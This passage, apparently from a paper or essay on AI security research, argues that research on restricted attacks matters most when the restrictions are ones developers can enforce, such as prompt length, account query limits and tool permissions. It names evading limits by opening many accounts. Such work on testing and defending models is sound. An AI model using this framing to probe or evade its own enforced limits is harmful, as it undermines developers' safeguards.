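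A developer can enforce some other restrictions. Attackers can ignore a limit on pixel changes, but they cannot send a longer prompt than the system accepts, ask more questions than their account allows, or use a tool that the model has no permission to operate. Proofs based on such limits would apply to real attackers as long as the limits hold and attackers cannot evade them, for example by opening many accounts. Research on restricted attacks is therefore most useful when it studies limits that a developer can enforce. Unrestricted attacks are still needed to find out whether those limits hold and how much harm attackers can do within them.
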